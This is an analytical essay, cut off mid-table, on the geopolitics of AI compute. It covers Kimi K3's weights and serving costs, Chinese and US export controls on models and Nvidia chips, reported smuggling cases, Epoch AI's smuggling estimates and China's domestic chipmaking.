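Weights come with a configuration file that describes the network, since software needs this information to run the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* uses this file and Moonshot's documents to describe the model, which has 93 layers and a mixture-of-experts design. In nearly every layer, a small network called a router scores 896 groups of parameters, the "experts", for each token. The 16 experts with the highest scores process the token, along with two that process every token, and the layer combines their results. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token.

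A competitor can copy this design, but the file doesn't show how much each part helped. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. It credits one component, which lets a layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, with about 25 percent higher training efficiency for under 2 percent overhead. Checking these figures would require training models with and without the component.

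The receiver also gets a working model to adapt. In March 2026, the Japanese technology company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's Sea-Lion model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects needed only enough compute to adapt an existing model, which cost less than training a large one from scratch.

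Someone running the model can also record its full probabilities, which makes distillation more effective than buying answers does.

The weights don't include the training text, the code that prepared it or the programs that ran the training, and they don't show which experiments failed. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its own platform, says the size of the training data and the methods Moonshot used to collect and label it are undisclosed. Moonshot has published some of its methods separately, but someone with only the K3 files could not repeat the training. To get a better base model, they would have to wait for Moonshot's next release or develop one themselves.

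Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, provides much of what K3 leaves out. The institute published the final weights, the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training, so a researcher can remove part of the data, train again and see what changes. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and learned from roughly six trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so repeating the main run would take a little over 10²⁴ operations. At the same assumed rent, that would cost about $2 million, which few universities could afford.

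### The chips needed to run Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, gives their format as MXFP4, which uses four bits for each parameter. Parameters come in groups of 32, and each group shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were in this format, the file would contain

2.8 × 10¹² × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10¹² bytes

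or 1.49 terabytes. The actual file is about 70 gigabytes larger because Moonshot stored some parts more precisely, including the attention layers. About 50 billion parameters at two bytes each would account for the difference.

All the weights have to be in memory, even though K3 uses under 4 percent of its parameters for each token, because the next token may need different experts. Twenty H100s would be just enough to hold them. H100s usually come in machines of eight, so a buyer would need three machines, with 24 chips and 1.92 terabytes of memory. That leaves 360 gigabytes for everything else, including the data the model stores for every token of every conversation. K3 accepts conversations of up to about a million tokens, so this data can take up a lot of memory.

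Newer chips have more memory. Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with K3. Eight B300s have 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, which is enough to hold K3 in one machine.

Moonshot recommends far more hardware than this for serving customers. The cloud company Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot advises 64 or more chips and has not published a minimum. At $2 per chip-hour, 24 H100s would cost about $420,000 a year and 64 about $1.1 million.

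An organisation can avoid this by paying Moonshot, which charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output. A 64-chip cluster costs $128 an hour, enough to buy about 8.5 million output tokens from Moonshot. Ignoring Moonshot's smaller charge for input, the cluster is cheaper only if it generates more than about 2,400 tokens a second around the clock. At 50 tokens a second per user, that means serving nearly 50 users at all times. A company with less traffic would need another reason to run K3 itself, such as keeping its documents away from Moonshot.

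At the same assumed speed, the 24 H100s would take 89 years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who downloads the weights avoids nearly all of that compute, but still has to buy or rent a few dozen export-controlled chips to run the model.

### How far open models lag

Researchers usually express the lag as the time an open model takes to match a closed model's score. If the best closed models gain 15 points a year on an index and the best open model is 5 points behind, the lag is four months, assuming steady progress.

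In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated from its benchmark index that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The estimates overlap, but an open model can be close to the frontier in general and further behind in a particular skill.

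In Moonshot's own comparisons, the gap varies by task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 percent, compared with 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot ran K3 with its own software for using tools and took the best published results for the other two models, so these small differences mean little. On CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, K3 scored 23.4 percent, compared with 28.6 for Fable and 32.3 for Sol.

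The newest figures suggest a shorter lag on some tasks. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only six weeks before Moonshot published the weights. But these are again Moonshot's own tests, and companies tend to publicise the benchmarks on which their models do well, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent index.

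As with o1, counting from release dates may also understate how far ahead the leaders are.

In April, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between open and closed models had grown, while the lag in capability had stayed roughly constant. Open developers must have made up for some of the missing compute in other ways, perhaps through better algorithms and data, or through distillation, which American officials allege in K3's case. If the compute gap keeps growing, open developers will need ever larger gains of this kind to stay four months behind.

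### Why companies open or close their models

A company that publishes its weights gives up sales to anyone who can run the model themselves. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers accepted this loss because openness brought them trust and users around the world. A company slightly behind the frontier also has less to lose, because customers willing to pay for the best closed model would have gone elsewhere.

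In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also argued that open models would let users keep their data private, let outsiders look for safety problems, and let Meta benefit from other developers' improvements. Companies can reverse such policies quickly. Meta later turned towards closed models, while Baidu gave up its commitment to them after DeepSeek's success with R1.

Moonshot tries to get both wide use and revenue from K3. Its licence lets people download, change and redistribute the model, but a business that sells access to it needs a separate agreement once the business's revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, points out that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds this limit. Moonshot can enforce the rule against large cloud companies because they advertise what they sell and can be sued. It would have much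 more trouble finding out who runs K3 privately.

Some developers keep models closed because criminals can run an open model without anybody watching. A company that sells access to its model can close a hacker's account, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. A Bloomberg article by Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

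Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro but left cybersecurity material out of its training. According to Metro Libre, the published model still solves 81 percent of the problems in one hard cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without this restriction. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told Bloomberg that the approach was a good compromise, but that no current method could remove the risk completely.

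### Has Chinese policy changed?

The Chinese government encouraged open releases but began to supervise them more closely in 2026. In early July, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating this as settled policy, because Xi had also asked for AI to be secure and controllable.

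On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the weights, source code and architecture of certain models. The requirement would cover any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best in any of several respects.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, while four, including K3, had passed the parameter threshold. Mixture-of-experts models can be very large without using much compute, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens, more than ten times the number in the first release of FineWeb, to reach 10²⁶ operations. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would need about 6 trillion.

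The draft is less strict towards open models than these thresholds suggest. It would exempt technology already made public through open release or published papers. For models not yet released, the ministries may offer automatic approval of open publication, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to sell access over the internet. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

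One part of the announcement took effect at once and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules arrive. A social media account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit.

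Chinese policy has thus moved towards asking companies to report releases, and perhaps to get permission for the largest, without stopping them. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal. The rules' effect will depend on whether the promised automatic approval is automatic in practice. If it isn't, China could delay future releases but could not recall K3.

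### Protecting closed weights from theft

Companies that keep their weights private have to protect them from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the five security levels, which range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. A later RAND study adapted these levels for algorithmic insights. For weights, RAND recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and making it harder to extract weights through the systems customers use.

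Weights are in some ways easier to protect than ideas, because a person can't memorize a file as large as Kimi K3's weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights, since text answers take up little space. At one megabyte a second, copying out a file the size of K3's would take 18 days, which gives the company time to notice.

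The computers that serve customers need a copy of the model's weights. A company with data centres in several countries therefore has several copies to guard, and stealing any one of them gives a thief all the weights. Meta's arrangement with LLaMA was even less secure, because Meta gave complete copies to people whose computers it didn't control.

### American controls on weights and access

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so it provides little evidence of whether a government can keep weights from spreading. ChinaTalk describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*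 (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

The same administration went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, press reports said that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

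Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone late that Friday (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two weeks later the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

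The order went further than the 2025 rule by covering use of a model over the internet, even when the customer never received the weights. Mayer Brown points out that the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the order exceeded the government's authority.

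Anthropic could shut off every customer within hours because it had kept Fable's weights, whereas Meta could never recover LLaMA. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell customers apart, so Americans lost access along with everyone else. If it had published the weights, the order could not have cut off people who had already downloaded them.

After the order ended, the government mostly went back to letting AI companies decide whom to serve. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the law at the time did not stop their subsidiaries from buying access. Anthropic had reportedly acted against distillation through such subsidiaries. A company based in China could therefore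 lawfully use some American models through an office abroad without obtaining their weights.

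## Nvidia chips and China: controlling a physical good

A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip can use it for anything, whereas one that uses an American model through an office abroad never receives the model's weights. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which Nvidia chips China may buy. Chinese companies have still obtained a good deal of American computing power by buying permitted or smuggled chips and by renting chips in other countries.

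### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. For AI chips, the decision depends on how fast the chip is, where it is going and who will own or use it.

BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. It performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in another format.

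BIS sorts destinations into country groups and places China in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo. BIS can also restrict sales to a particular company by placing it on the Entity List. The controls also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product rule" extends them to certain foreign goods made with American technology. BIS may review a licence application with a "presumption of denial" or case by case.

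### From the A800 to the H200

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that reached 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could legally buy them for a year, and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s.

In October 2023, BIS replaced its connection speed test with a performance density test, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by splitting one fast chip into several small ones. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because buyers had been routing chips through third countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export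 Restrictions on Advanced Chips* adds that sellers had to notify BIS before exporting some chips that fell just below the threshold. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, evidently because it thought some sellers had missed it.

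Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but moved data in and out of memory very quickly, which made it good for running models. China bought almost 1.5 million of them before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of each Nvidia chip China bought legally.

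| Chip | Period of legal sales | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Including a smaller number of AMD chips, the total is just over 460,000 H100-equivalents. About 86 percent came from chips China bought after the first controls, partly because demand for AI chips was still low when the A100 came out. The conversion understates the H20, which may be better than an H100 at running models.

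The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but the Trump administration dropped it days earlier and did not replace it for another eighteen months. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that during this gap data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

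In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more advanced chips though not its best, to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that in January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing export licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the buyer has to keep unauthorised users from reaching them over a network. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

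The administration approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a congressional committee. The chips included H200s and the MI325X, a roughly comparable AMD chip, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The total is for approvals, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

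BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there unusually likely to end up in forbidden destinations. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, restricted renting chips to Chinese customers.

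### How smugglers moved the chips

The US Justice Department has brought about six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly removed the Nvidia labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China and replaced them with the name of a nonexistent company, The Korea Times reports.

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with it, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China. Prosecutors allege that a front company ordered the servers and that brokers sent most of them on through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to loosen labels and serial numbers from the real ones.

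The only definite figure in the indictment is $510 million, the value of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the front company had nowhere to store or use the quantities it was buying. BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to that company long before the charges became public, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people in August 2026 with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. The accused used forklifts and shipping containers, according to a New York Times report cited by GZERO Media. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that such machines were too big to smuggle.

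Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify where they will use them and to admit inspectors. But it often leaves the checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to make the sale, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. Smugglers are at risk only until the chips reach China, because vendors there may legally sell chips exported in violation of American rules. Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips as recently as November 2026, and their purchases are on the public record.

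### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, may have diverted nearly as much computing power as the Super Micro scheme, but nobody has proved it. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 in the company's servers. These figures leave about 50,000 processors unaccounted for, but they don't establish where those processors went.

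The U.S. Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation. Singapore is investigating whether someone made false declarations about the servers, and whether machines sent to Malaysia then went elsewhere. Officials from both countries inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned one of its executives, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, and in early December it was still unclear whether criminal charges would follow.

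Huang testified about smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that when senators asked about this, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since some time in 2024, which was before Nvidia stopped supplying it.

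Huang said in his opening statement, reported by TRT Haber, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. He argued that no company could stop smuggling on its own. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he refused to appear on 17 December.

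Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is working in. It offered the software to customers as an option in 2025, and just before the hearing it announced that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use a tracking tool. It has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

### Estimating what nobody declares

Epoch AI estimated how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Smugglers have to divert chips from the legitimate supply chain and then resell them in China, so Epoch made one estimate from evidence of diversion and another from evidence of resale.

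The evidence of diversion comes from indictments and press investigations. The cases they describe involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89 percent of the total, while the smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case and allowed that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

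Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. It assumed that about 25 percent had been detected, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smugglers are more likely to be found out eventually than to be caught in the act, since one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Epoch AI's main text gives a very wide range for the detection rate, from 10 to 80 percent, while one of its notes gives 10 to 60 percent.

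The guess about the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. If known cases had brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the implied total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's own estimate from the diversion evidence was 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the evidence of resale comes from journalists who contacted sellers in China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips had entered China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force, and that one reseller had handled about $400 million of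 that.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could raise it much further. From the resale evidence, Epoch AI estimated a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

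Both results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see which totals are common. Epoch AI then averaged the two results, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. It estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI compute in China and roughly 3 percent of the world's. If the true number were 1.6 million, most of the AI compute in China would be smuggled.

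The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests. Averaging two estimates justifies a narrower interval only if their errors are independent, and some of the same cases and press reports appear in both.

Earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added its own 2025 estimate to that figure, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents over the two years. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Epoch AI's resale estimate also borrows heavily from the CNAS method, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. A single news story can also change these estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate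 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges became public.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up every source it could find, including chips made in China.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
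| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A follow-up article on the same site puts the total at about 2.7 million. Either figure is around 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. Without the rented chips, China had about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world total. With Epoch AI's smuggling figure in place of ChinaTalk's, smuggled chips are a third of those physically in China.

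These totals exclude the 880,000 chips that the United States had approved by May 2026. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so if all the approved chips arrived, they would increase the computing power in China by nearly half. They would also exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025, so six months of licensing could add more computing power than two years of smuggling.

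The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much compute China needs to train and run its models, and also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It calculates that China needs at least 558,000, then assumes that only 20 percent of all its chips are working at a given moment. If 10 percent were working, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and if 30 percent were, it would be 1.9 million.

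This calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Average use, based on the article's figures, is about 271,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing that by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. The close match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for the total.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia without bringing them into China. ChinaTalk estimates that this provides about a million H100-equivalents, making it the largest and least certain source of compute in its count. The estimate includes known projects and an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Korea Times cites a recent S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of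 Johor's data centre capacity.

Price is one reason to rent. In two of the cases Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price for an H100 is about $25,000, while some black-market sales are at about $50,000. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, $50,000 pays for nearly three years of renting, and the customer doesn't have to find electricity or a building.

During training, chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training data and collect the result. The delays on the long connection to China that ChinaTalk cites are therefore a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs. Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

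For years, American law seemed to allow such rentals. BIS had treated renting out computing capacity like letting people use software remotely, which it did not count as an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. In November 2026, BIS claimed that the rule had always covered them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban on something companies had reasonably thought was legal.

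The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other D:5 countries. An H100 has 15,840 TPP, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, a customer with that many chips would need 2.8 years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest Chinese runs.

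BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A developer that rented just under the limit at several sites would therefore exceed it by linking them to train one model, but would not need to link them to run many copies of a finished model. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media.

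Rented compute is still rivalrous, because nobody else can use a chip's processing power while a Chinese company is using it. The owner can also end the rental and give the chip to another customer, so the government can hope to cut off access to chips that left the United States years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer.

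However, the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies when the rule began have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. In that time, a customer with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 78 days.

BIS depends on foreign data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. A Chinese company could hide its identity by using an intermediary, although the rule also covers indirect access. The government's legal authority is also uncertain, as it was with the order on Anthropic's models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had backed legislation to give it that authority.

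### Why a smuggled chip is not a leaked file

After one person uploaded LLaMA, anyone could download a copy, but a smuggler has to buy, disguise, ship and deliver every server. A customer who wants twice the compute has to pay for twice the machines. When BIS stopped shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case, China kept the servers it had already received but could not copy them.

The buyer then has to power and maintain the chips. If Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents consisted entirely of H100s, they would need about 990 megawatts, including networking and cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia does not service smuggled machines, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burned out.

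Chips also become outdated. A B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a company with 1,000 H100s has the equivalent of 400 B200s. A copy of LLaMA became outdated too, but its owner could download a better model for free. A company that relies on smuggled chips must keep smuggling them to keep up with competitors that buy new ones legally.

Chips can be traced through invoices, customs declarations, serial numbers and warehouse space. Bloomberg discovered that some of Megaspeed's processors were missing by comparing imports with Nvidia's list of installed servers. Large orders also attract attention, and one broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff. Nobody could have compiled similar records of who has copied LLaMA. But records help only if someone checks them in time, and Megaspeed had been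 buying chips since 2023 by the time Nvidia cut it off.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls seem to have reduced how much compute China has. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled through 2025 provided about as much compute as one American company, xAI, had at the time. Smuggled chips also cost more. In one case on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, so the buyer got about half as much compute for its money.

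It is harder to say how much China would have bought without controls. Huang complained in 2025 that the rules had closed a $50 billion Chinese AI market to American companies. If China had spent half of that on H100s at $25,000 each, it would have gained a million chips in a year, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025. The comparison is rough because Huang had an interest in stressing lost sales and Nvidia might not have had that many chips to spare.

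Critics of the controls can reply that Chinese companies kept finding other ways to get compute. Nvidia designed new chips to comply with the 2022 and 2023 rules, and China legally bought far more American compute after the first controls than before. Smuggling grew after the H20 ban. In 2026, the best Chinese open models were still only months behind the best American models of any kind. Huang also argues that the controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers by protecting them from American competition.

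Much of this reflects what the American government chose to allow. It permitted the A800, H800 and H20 for a time, approved the H200, and did not act against foreign rentals until November 2026. Smuggled chips make up about 23 percent of the compute China gets from foreign chips by ChinaTalk's count, or about 31 percent using Epoch AI's higher figure. Smuggling shows how well the government can enforce a ban, but the other routes were open mostly because it had not imposed one or had left its meaning unclear.

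Even a strict ban would be better at limiting China's total compute than at stopping a determined buyer from getting some. The broker's 2,400 chips, if they were H100s, could run 100 copies of Kimi K3 at 24 chips each, or complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in about eleven months. Controls that stop most chips can therefore do a lot to keep Chinese companies from serving as many customers or running as many experiments as American ones. But if a government wants to keep a dangerous model out of a particular laboratory, one missed shipment may be enough for the controls to fail.

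## Huawei and SMIC: learning to make AI chips

The United States can stop a shipment of chips or end a foreign rental, but it can't do the same with chips that China makes itself. Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, lead the Chinese effort. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC now makes most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That would roughly double ChinaTalk's count of all Chinese-made AI compute, but Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei that year.

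### From a design to a working chip

Engineers lay out a chip's circuits in specialised software. A factory then builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Other machines etch away material where the pattern requires it and deposit new material. After many rounds of this, the factory cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies.

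An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base with thousands of fine wires.

| Step | Leading companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon |
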